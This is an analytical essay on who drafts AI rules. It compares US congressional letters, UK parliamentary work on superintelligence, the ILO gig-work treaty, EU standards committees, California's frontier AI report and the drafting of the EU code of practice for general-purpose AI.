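House Democrats circulated a letter by Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona representative, urging President Trump to lead an international effort to set global rules for AI (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*). They aimed the request at Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, planned for 24 September 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that AI could endanger humanity.

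On 18 September, 29 House Democrats, including Ansari, wrote to the secretaries of state and the treasury about talks with China. They asked that the talks aim for shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent channel for AI emergencies, action on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between the two countries' researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, published a similar request on the day of the summit, emphasizing testing and incident reporting.

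Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators went furthest. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they asked for a formal agreement with China on developing and testing frontier models, with technical means of verifying that both sides complied.

Trump had no obligation to act on any of these requests. Earlier that month he had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The letters indicated what some members would support, but a treaty would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part, and Cantwell's letter had 17 signatures.

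Senators have also had trouble finding out what standards the administration applies when it reviews frontier models before release, under a voluntary scheme that Trump created by executive order. In August, five Democratic senators pressed for answers about the administration's opaque criteria for judging national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026). Senators asked for a reply within 30 days in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) and argued that such reviews ultimately need a public framework in law, written with Congress.

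In June 2026 two members of Congress, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft of a national law, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", which would override some state laws, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, and any bill would also need to pass the Senate.

### Westminster and superintelligence

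The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses and several parties, held a long inquiry into AI. It questioned lawyers in December 2025 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025), then the AI minister and executives from Microsoft and Meta in February 2026. Its September 2026 report called for a new AI law with heavier duties for riskier systems and a single regulator to enforce it. The committee also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It wanted the government to keep leading at AI summits and to seek to join international agreements on AI safety.

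The government does not have to accept any of this. A comprehensive AI bill could appear in the next King's Speech, the government's programme for a parliamentary session, but that is unlikely before late 2027.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September. The non-profit ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban AI systems that can seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Because this defines superintelligence by what it could do to a government, a developer could not easily tell from the definition whether a model in training would be banned. The bill's effect would depend largely on how the government used its proposed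 power to restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the US Congress.

More than 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban and an international agreement. But bills by individual members rarely become law, and without government backing Mondaq expected this one to make little progress after its second reading, which the Commons had planned for 13 November. The Jakarta Post opinion article *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the debate's shift toward security matters more than the bill's chances. Once AI safety becomes a security issue, it argues, governments accept higher economic costs and rely less on voluntary promises. That could help the campaigners get stricter rules, but it could also give legislators less say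 in them, because governments usually tell parliaments less about security negotiations than about technology policy.

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists of parliamentary committee chairs, that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wanted governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, that developers must be open about risks, and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The government's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

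The MPs could question Burnham about this plan, but a government institute is writing the standards. Burnham said his alarm came from conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies. The MPs' campaign may have made it politically easier for him to act, though his compact does not ban superintelligence. If governments adopt the compact as an ordinary G20 declaration, Parliament will not vote on ratifying it.

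### Whether the authors will ratify

Supporters of giving legislators seats argue that a parliament will more readily ratify a text that its own members helped to write. Those members can raise objections while the drafters can still address them, and they can explain the compromises to their colleagues. They would also look foolish if they opposed their own work.

Three arms control treaties from the 1970s had stalled in the US Senate, so in 1985 its leaders formed a bipartisan group of senators to observe the talks with the Soviet Union in Geneva. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. The observers may have helped, but it also helped that Ronald Reagan, who had a reputation for being tough on the Soviet Union, had signed the treaty.

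The European Convention is a more awkward example for supporters of involving legislators in drafting. Gisela Stuart, a Labour MP representing the British Parliament, sat on its praesidium, and a few months after the convention finished she published a pamphlet criticising the draft constitution. Her Conservative colleague, David Heathcoat-Amory, signed the minority report. No national parliament rejected the constitution, but parliaments with government majorities usually approve what their governments have signed. The constitution failed when French and Dutch voters, who had no part in drafting it, rejected it in referendums.

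Only a few legislators draft a bill, but the colleagues they leave out also vote on it. On 4 June 2026 three Democrats who chair a House commission on AI declared that the Obernolte–Trahan draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and that they did not support it as it stood. They had spent months consulting companies, unions, academics and campaign groups, according to the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, 2026). In September two of the three, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, joined Obernolte and Trahan in a bipartisan letter urging House leaders to act on AI, though signing a letter that calls for legislation is easier than supporting a particular bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

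Supporters can answer that a delegation should include the opposition and report to its parliament throughout the drafting, so that more members can object before the vote. This would probably help with treaties, but not with a code or declaration that needs no ratification. Legislators are useful in drafting those texts mainly because they may later write the national laws that rely on them.

### Whether they know enough

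The usual objection to giving legislators seats is that they lack expertise. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House, made this argument in a September 2026 television interview, quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He said Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it, and that regulation should be a partnership with the companies. Many legislators admit they lack expertise. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the South African parliament's committee on digital technologies, told an IPU webinar in May 2026 that parliaments cannot effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand.

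Margareta Cederfelt, a Swedish MP, replied at the April assembly that members need not be technology experts, because their job is to make laws, supervise governments and protect the rights of the people they represent. Legislators can also learn from experts. While the European Parliament worked on the AI Act, its other lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, arranged briefings for colleagues with experts and interested parties, according to Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023). In November 2024, Ireland's parliament set up a committee solely for AI, which draws on an advisory council of academics, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026).

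Governments do not always know better either. South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in 2026 after public feedback, in which some people pointed out that parts of the draft were written using AI. Companies have the knowledge, but most of the material changes they made to existing commitments in their safety frameworks weakened, moved or removed those commitments.

Political judgement and technical detail are harder to separate than Cederfelt's reply implies. Whether a threshold refers to "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon or to a measured gain on a named test affects how much risk the public bears. A legislator who leaves that choice to the experts hands over part of the political decision, and one who does not understand it may not notice when somebody weakens the wording. This is a good reason for legislators in a drafting body to have advisers who do not work for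 the developers.

On other questions, legal and political experience helps a great deal. Several British regulators told the human rights committee that their greatest difficulty was a lack of resources rather than powers. But the committee found an important gap in the law. No regulator can test a model before its release or stop the release, and developers deal with the AI Security Institute only by choice. Anthropic has since decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release. The committee recommended that Parliament create a regulator with the power to set codes of practice, rather than trying to specify the missing tests itself.

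## How industry and civil society take part

The European Convention gave companies and campaign groups a Forum they could write to, but no seats. Other bodies give them votes, put them on the committees that write the text, appoint a few of them as individuals, or ask everybody for comments on a draft. The Council of Europe admitted observers to its AI treaty talks, and some people propose seating citizens chosen by lot. In each case, it matters who picks the outsiders, who decides on the text and who pays for people to attend.

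| Arrangement | Who selects | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting seats: International Labour Organization | Governments, in agreement with the main employers' organisations and unions | Governments, employers and workers, by a two-thirds vote | Governments |
| Technical committees: CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Experts by consensus, then national bodies by vote | Mostly the experts' employers |
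| Appointed body: the UN's scientific panel | The UN secretary-general proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The panel, on its own reports | The UN provides the staff |
| Written comment: California's working group | Nobody, since anyone may write | The authors | The commenters |

### Votes for employers and unions

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, has given employers and unions votes since its founding in 1919. Under the ILO constitution, each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to a yearly conference. Delegates vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against her own government's position.

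The government names all four delegates, but the constitution requires it to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations and unions. The conference can reject an improperly chosen delegate by a two-thirds vote. If a government names an employer but no worker, the employer may speak but not vote, so the government gains no votes by leaving the worker's seat empty. Governments also pay the travel costs of their whole delegations, including people who may oppose them.

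The ILO's conference needs two thirds of the votes cast to adopt a convention, the ILO's term for a treaty. If every state sent a full delegation and everybody voted, governments would have half the votes, and employers and workers a quarter each. So governments can't adopt a treaty alone. Employers can't block one alone either, but if they vote together, they can do it with just over a sixth of the government votes.

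UN Today's *How are international labour standards born?* explains that an ILO treaty usually takes two consecutive annual conferences. Before the first, the ILO's permanent staff send out a report on existing law with a questionnaire. After the first conference, they circulate a draft for comment and bring a revised version to the second.

The latest treaty to come through this process covers people who find work through apps and websites, from taxi drivers to data labellers. According to the ILO's *Realizing Decent Work in the Platform Economy*, a set of training slides, experts met in October 2022, and the ILO's executive board put the subject on the agenda for 2025 in March 2023. The ILO's secretariat sent out a questionnaire in January 2024 and published a summary of the replies, with proposed conclusions, in February 2025.

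The conference gave the subject to a committee, which met in June 2025 with 140 government, 90 employer and 220 worker representatives, according to *Is This a Giant Leap in the Making?* (2025), an account by CICOPA, an international federation of cooperatives. Members had to decide whether to write a binding treaty. The employers' group thought the ILO should guide national laws rather than make them, but the committee voted 1,480 to 1,064 for a treaty accompanied by a non-binding "recommendation". The totals exceed the number of people in the room because ILO committees weight votes so that governments, employers and workers count equally. The result would be consistent with all the workers voting yes, all the employers voting no and governments splitting about three to one in favour.

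The committee then ran short of time. In 26 sittings it agreed on the definitions, the scope and one provision about automated systems. The World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), which gives the view of the staffing industry, puts this at about 15% of the text.

The Office did the drafting for the next year, much as the praesidium did between sessions of the European Convention. It circulated a full draft in August 2025. Respondents asked for a shorter treaty that would set out principles and leave more to national law, without reopening anything the committee had already agreed. In its revised draft of March 2026, the Office moved some of the detailed rules on workers' personal data from the treaty to the recommendation. In June 2026, the delegates ran out of time again and did not finish the recommendation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO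 Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Any details moved there for flexibility have no official standing until a later conference takes them up.

The ILO's conference adopted the treaty, *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain abstained. The American delegate urged "extreme caution with respect to prescriptive binding regulations in fast-evolving areas", according to The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*.

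During the negotiations, employers and a few governments pressed for looser rules, while unions and most governments wanted stronger ones. Yet only 44 of the 450 delegates who took part in the vote withheld their support. Employers hold about a quarter of the votes at a well-attended conference, so most of them must have voted for the treaty. The Nation's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that the secretary-general of the International Organisation of Employers approved of the treaty because it lets each country decide by its own criteria who counts as an employee. The unions' international confederation also welcomed it, but warned that it lets governments exclude some categories of worker if they give reasons.

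The treaty's AI provisions require companies to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a serious decision, such as the closing of an account, and for a review with human involvement. Employers and unions had votes on these rules, whereas companies and campaign groups had no vote on the OECD's AI principles, which ministers adopted.

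Every member state, including those whose governments voted no, must bring a new ILO treaty before its parliament, or whichever authority can act on it, within a year of the conference, or 18 months in exceptional cases. If parliament refuses to ratify, the government only has to report from time to time on its law and on what prevents ratification. A state that ratifies must accept the whole text, without the reservations that many UN treaties allow, because the ILO regards each treaty as a package that three parties agreed. This treaty takes effect for a country twelve months after it ratifies, provided that at least two countries have ratified it.

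### Who gets left out in Geneva

Employers and unions vote at the International Labour Organization (ILO), but civil society groups do not. Human Rights Watch commented on the platform work treaty throughout the drafting but could not vote. When the ILO adopted a treaty on domestic workers in 2011, many domestic workers' organisations celebrated from the public gallery and the corridors.

Louis (2019), in *Who Decides?*, found that a seat is necessary but not enough for influence inside the ILO. Influence also takes money, personal commitment and time, above all long service on the Governing Body, the 56-member executive that sets the conference's agenda. The conference elects most of the Governing Body's members every three years, but the vote is usually a formality because the international union and employer federations have already chosen their candidates. Most employer and worker members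 stay for two terms and some for decades; a Mexican trade unionist served from 1954 to 1999. Newcomers at the conference rely on these veterans. Delegates also told Louis that the ILO really has four parties, since the Office guides negotiations while it prepares them.

Louis also describes the problem of deciding which delegates are independent. When the Soviet Union rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1954, the other members kept Soviet employer and union representatives off the Governing Body. No Russian employer sat on it until the end of the 1990s, and then only as a non-voting deputy. A frontier AI body with company seats would face the same problem, because some of the leading developers are Chinese, and other members might doubt whether their delegates could disagree with Beijing.

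### From proposal to ballot in a technical committee

The AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards. A *harmonised standard* is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, regulators must presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. For frontier models, companies can rely on the code of practice only until a harmonised standard exists, so technical committees could end up writing the rules for those models too.

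In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write standards for the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its worldwide counterpart is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In 2023 SC 42 produced the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its use of AI but not how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

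Both committees work roughly the same way. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, vote on whether to take up a proposal. At ISO and the IEC, a committee of SC 42's size also needs at least five countries to promise experts. The national bodies name these experts, who meet in a working group and write drafts by consensus. Consensus means that no important interest keeps up a serious objection.

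The draft then goes to a ballot of the national bodies, which collect comments at home before they vote. At ISO and the IEC, each participating country has one vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries more weight and normally vote twice, first in an "enquiry" on a draft that members can still change, then in a "formal vote" on the final wording. Companies and campaigners have no vote, so they have to persuade the other experts in the working group, or the national committee that decides how their country will vote.

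*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 members of JTC 21. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and only about one in ten came from civil society. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it had an interest in this finding, and membership shows who could take part, not who wrote what. The imbalance is still unsurprising, given what participation requires.

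Drafting standards takes years of frequent meetings. Someone has to pay for each expert's time and travel, and sometimes for membership of a national body, and a company with a product to sell has an obvious reason to do so. A multinational can also put staff on the national committees of several countries at once. A small charity may not have even one person who can follow the technical language, and there are many standards to follow. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, include someone who helped compile a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. The Commission funds four European organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standards work. They can join the drafting but cannot vote in the ballots.

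Participation is also uneven across countries. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that rich countries and their companies dominate AI rule-making, and that their economic power and their power over rules reinforce each other. ISO gives each country one vote, but this helps a poorer country only if it has people to send to the working group, because most of the choices are made before the ballot.

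### How a late standard postponed the law

The Commission wanted the high-risk standards by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the deadline. The duties that the standards were supposed to explain were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, largely because companies would otherwise have had to comply without standards to follow. Other reasons were that national authorities were also behind and many companies had lobbied for more time. The EU gave final approval to the change in June 2026. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

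If a law waits for a standard and a committee full of company experts finishes it late, the companies get more time without the new duties. This can happen without anyone stalling on purpose. A company expert may sincerely want another round of comments on a bad clause, but his employer loses nothing from the delay.

In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up six badly delayed drafts. They allowed the drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without a formal vote. They also had small groups of experts already on the committee finish the drafts before they went back to the working groups. Critics objected that the boards had changed the rules partway through and weakened the consensus on which the standards' authority rests. Small, fast drafting groups also suit people who work on standards full time. Skipping the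 formal vote removes a last chance to reject a text, which matters most to people who took no part in drafting it.

Under the AI Act, the Commission may write *common specifications* if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, including ones that don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. It must first consult an advisory forum in which civil society has seats alongside industry. National governments then vote on the text in committee. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as it would by following a harmonised standard. A company that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least as good.

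This fallback should encourage companies to finish on time, since they would probably not choose the text the Commission would write. But the threat depends on the Commission's ability to carry it out. Many of the people who understand the subject well enough to write a specification already sit on JTC 21, and the EU's decision to move the dates suggests that it didn't want to proceed without them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that industry's role in standard-setting, together with the discretion the Act leaves to companies, could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

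### Appointed experts at the UN

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two AI bodies in which outsiders can take part, though neither body writes rules.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of a country or employer. The secretary-general invited applications, received more than 2,600 and proposed the 40 members. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel is meant to summarise the evidence on AI in reports that are relevant to policy but don't recommend particular policies.

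The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, is a meeting for governments and everyone else with an interest. Companies and campaign groups can speak there, but the outcome is a summary by the two chairs. Nobody negotiates or votes on the text, so groups have little to lose if they are ignored and governments have little reason to fight over what they hear.

Because panel members serve as individuals, whoever selects them largely determines whose views the body reflects. An open call limits this power a little because rejected applicants and member states can see who was chosen. The appointed AI for Good Commission, by contrast, includes company executives but no one from civil society. That may be reasonable for a body that promotes useful applications of AI, but it would be a poor model for one that drafts safety standards, since no member would have a reason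 to ask for stricter rules than the companies are comfortable with.

### Written comments in California

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI safety bill and asked three people to advise the state on what to do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Scholars from their three institutions wrote the advice, and the group had no members from companies or campaign groups.

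After early comments from invited experts, the group published a draft in March 2025 with an online feedback form. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 60 submissions, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter. That is a far better balance than on JTC 21, probably because writing a comment takes days rather than the years needed to serve on a committee. The total was small compared with the more than 8,700 responses the White House received when it asked for views on its AI action plan in early 2025.

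The final report has a section on what commenters said and what changed in response, which most consultations don't offer. The clearest example is using training computation to decide which models a law covers. All the commenters who raised this agreed that the measure has serious flaws, but some thought it necessary anyway, and others wanted the report to dismiss it more firmly. The final report criticizes relying on it alone more strongly than the draft did, and mentions that better algorithms and "distillation" (training one model on another's output) make the number less informative.

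Several commenters complained that the draft lacked precise definitions for reporting accidents and other harm after release. The final version puts more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that many trivial reports don't hide the serious ones. Commenters had also asked for a fuller discussion of whistleblowers, and the final version adds protections for people who are not employees. It also acknowledges that companies might challenge compulsory disclosure under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

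Other comments led to smaller changes. Some said AI companies had been more cooperative about safety than the tobacco and fossil fuel companies the draft compared them to. The authors added more about rewarding good behaviour but kept the comparisons. They said they disagreed with many of the criticisms. They also summarised comments on subjects such as jobs and education, but treated these as outside the governor's request.

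This is a fairly honest account, though it comes from the people who made the decisions. They summarised the comments without names, as promised, so readers can't tell whether companies got their way more often than campaigners. They attributed the changes to a combination of the feedback, their own further review and the pace of developments in AI, so some of the changes might have happened without the feedback.

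The legislature then followed only some of the group's advice. The group had advised against setting thresholds by company size, because small firms can build influential models, and against using training computation alone. The frontier AI law that Newsom signed in September 2025 does both. But it also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents, as the group had recommended, and it requires a yearly review of its definitions, much as the group had advised. Commenters who persuaded the group on thresholds had persuaded people who had no vote on the law. The EU code of practice took comments on a much larger scale, and its text later had legal consequences.

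### Knowledge, compliance and capture

One argument for giving companies a seat is that they have knowledge the committee needs. They train the models, run most of the tests and know what a given safeguard costs. Okolo and Raji cite a finding that industry produced 55% of all notable AI models. Outsiders often can't check what companies tell them, and some Californian commenters pointed out that independent evaluators struggle to get access to the models. A committee without company experts might write a test that nobody can run, or one that a model passes easily without being safe.

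The other argument for including industry is that companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, and less likely to fight them in court or in parliament. The ILO offers some support for this, since employers there resisted a binding treaty in 2025 but mostly voted for one in 2026. The number of governments that ratify it will be a better test, because employers who accepted the text in Geneva can still lobby against it at home.

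The objection to industry participation is *capture*, which happens when a body that is supposed to restrain an industry comes to serve it. This rarely takes bribery or even bad intentions. If companies supply most of the experts, the first drafts and the technical vocabulary, the other participants start from the companies' idea of what is reasonable. Louis's findings at the ILO suggest how this might happen elsewhere, since newcomers turn for advice to the people who can afford to keep coming.

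These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A drafting body can use what companies know without giving them any power over the result. The ILO constitution, for example, allows the conference to add technical experts to its committees "without power to vote". The compliance argument does support a vote, or something close to it, because people feel bound by a decision they could have affected. But that influence may also weaken the text. Employers accepted the platform treaty after it had become more flexible, and it's hard to say how much of the flexibility was good sense and how much was a concession to win their support.

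Counts of participants are of limited use in detecting capture. At the ILO in 2025, workers' representatives outnumbered employers' by more than two to one but had no extra voting power, because the committee weighted the groups equally. JTC 21's working groups have no such weighting and decide by consensus among whoever is present, so numbers matter a good deal there. In California the three sectors were nearly balanced, but none of them had any power. To detect capture, one would have to compare successive drafts clause by clause and see whose requests were adopted. The ILO publishes enough of its drafts and replies to allow this. Technical committees mostly share their working drafts only with members, so outsiders can't easily find out whether company experts are softening a standard or correcting it.

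The ILO's balance would also be hard to copy for frontier AI. An employer delegate speaks for firms across a country's whole economy, most of which have no particular stake in how a taxi app treats its drivers. Only about a dozen companies had published frontier safety frameworks by 2025, so an industry bench might consist largely of the firms that the standard is meant to restrain. Unions have dues-paying members, so one can ask which is the most representative. It's much less clear who could speak for everyone a dangerous model might harm, because campaign groups disagree about which harms matter most and few have members in the way that a union does.

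Many civil society groups depend on donations, some of which come from the technology industry. Faveri and colleagues propose ways to broaden participation in AI standards, and part of their roadmap covers the resources that civil society groups need. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and two of the ten outside advisers were standards staff at Microsoft. Faveri and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest, and their proposals may well be good. But a campaign group is in a weak position if it needs a company's money to negotiate with that company.

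Public funding would help civil society take part more than extra seats would. Governments already pay for union delegates to travel to Geneva and for consumer groups to follow European standards work, and the sums are small next to what a frontier developer spends on a single model. If a drafting body funded a few technically competent critics for as many years as the work takes, company experts could stay involved with much less risk of undue influence. The body would still need a fallback text in case the companies choose not to finish.

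## How comments become one text: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most extensive attempt so far to draft frontier AI rules with many parties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, while hundreds of companies, campaign groups, academics and copyright holders commented on three drafts. The commenters had no vote, but model developers could refuse to sign the final code, which gave them leverage that campaign groups lacked.

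### Why the law left the details to a code

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no separate rules for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added them late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct, while the European Parliament wanted binding duties. The compromise that December put brief duties into the law and left the explanation of how companies could meet them to a code.

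Article 53 requires providers to document their models, with exemptions for some open-source ones, and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

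Harmonised standards would normally have supplied the detail, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. But the duties for general-purpose models would start in August 2025, a year after the Act came into force. That was too soon for a standards committee, but experts could write a code in that time.

Lacourt (2024) reports in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Article 56 of the EU AI Act told the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code. The deadline was 2 May 2025. The article allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up the code, whereas civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". On paper, this gave model providers a stronger claim to take part than their critics had.

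### Thirteen drafters and three rounds of comment

In the summer of 2024 the AI Office invited interested parties to apply to take part and opened a consultation, which drew 427 submissions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits more than 1,000 stakeholders with contributing. But *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, states that more than 1,000 applied and the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations.

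The AI Office also chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, based on expertise and independence, including having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the working group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on how companies govern risk. Of the other two groups, one covered risk assessment and the other covered transparency and copyright. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair, later worked on California's frontier AI report.

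The drafters worked rather like the praesidium of the European Convention. They published a text, collected amendments and comments, and decided themselves what to change. Between drafts they held working group meetings, workshops with model providers, and meetings with member states and the European Parliament.

| Text | Published | Comments due | Responses | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
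| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 | 22 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 | 21 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | – | 18 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – | 12 |

The chairs had three weeks to read 354 responses and rewrite the first draft. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), they warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily settled, since they might not have reached it yet. Participants then had to comment over Christmas and the New Year.

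The drafters removed less than the falling number of promises suggests, because they merged many provisions. But the second draft had "key performance indicators", such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) had none. Many of the indicators measured paperwork more than safety, so losing them mattered little in itself, but it left a regulator with fewer numbers to check.

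### The list of systemic risks

The list of risks that every signatory must assess was among the most disputed parts of the code. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six that signatories would treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and "large-scale illegal discrimination".

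In the second draft, the chairs had signatories commit to including "selected" risks in their assessments but only invited them to draw on a list of "additional" risks, which included threats to infrastructure and fundamental rights. The chairs said they wanted a clear starting point, with room to add risks as these became better defined. Critics answered that the law's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and doesn't rank them below anything else.

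Large-scale discrimination was still on the mandatory list at this point. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which had seen the lobbying papers, Google and Microsoft then argued to member states in identical words that it should become optional. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to "other types of risk for potential consideration". A company would have to assess it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

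Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a lobbying victory. The timing fits, and the matching wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated. It is weaker evidence that they caused the change, since the chairs had their own legal argument. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and even a small, old model can discriminate against job applicants. But a biased model built into thousands of products could do harm on a larger scale than any single recruiter's software, and the same definition covers large-scale effects on fundamental rights.

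In March 2025 Brando Benifei and other members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act also objected. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, expressing "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the law (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). They warned that providers who adopted "more extreme political positions" might distort European elections (Fortune, 2025). Benifei told Fortune that the political climate, with the Trump administration hostile to European technology rules, might have contributed to the change.

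The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Its mandatory list has four risks: weapons of the kinds in the first draft, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination was not restored, and automated AI research remains only as one of the capabilities a company should consider when it looks for risks. But signatories must also follow a set process to identify any other systemic risks their model poses, including risks to fundamental rights. A company can still complete that process and conclude that it has found no such risks.

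### Testing by outsiders

In the first draft, signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of models with systemic risk, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". The draft included no exceptions to this commitment, but the chairs had not yet decided what "sufficient" or "appropriate" meant. They asked commenters what would make an evaluator suitable and whether testing before release was sometimes counterproductive.

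The second draft introduced the idea that a company might not need outside testers if its model was similar to one already assessed. It still named the AI Office as a possible evaluator.

The third draft made the requirement much more precise and added ways to avoid it. From 2 November 2025, before a model went on sale, outsiders would have to assess every systemic risk the company had identified. A company could skip this if it had safely derived the model from one already assessed, or if the model was at least as safe as another on the market. The second exemption required, among other things, that the model introduce no new risk scenarios and score no higher than the other model on benchmarks. Companies had to make their best efforts to find assessors, for example through a public call lasting at least two weeks. If nobody qualified came forward, a company could proceed but had to count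 the missing assessment as an extra source of uncertainty.

The chairs described the feedback they had received, mostly without naming who gave it. "Stakeholders" had asked for clearer criteria for similarity. Others doubted that there were enough competent evaluators, so the chairs delayed the start to November. Some feared for their trade secrets, so the chairs let companies reject evaluators who wouldn't protect those secrets, even if that left a company with no evaluator. After complaints about the AI Office's role, the chairs emphasized that companies could choose their own assessors.

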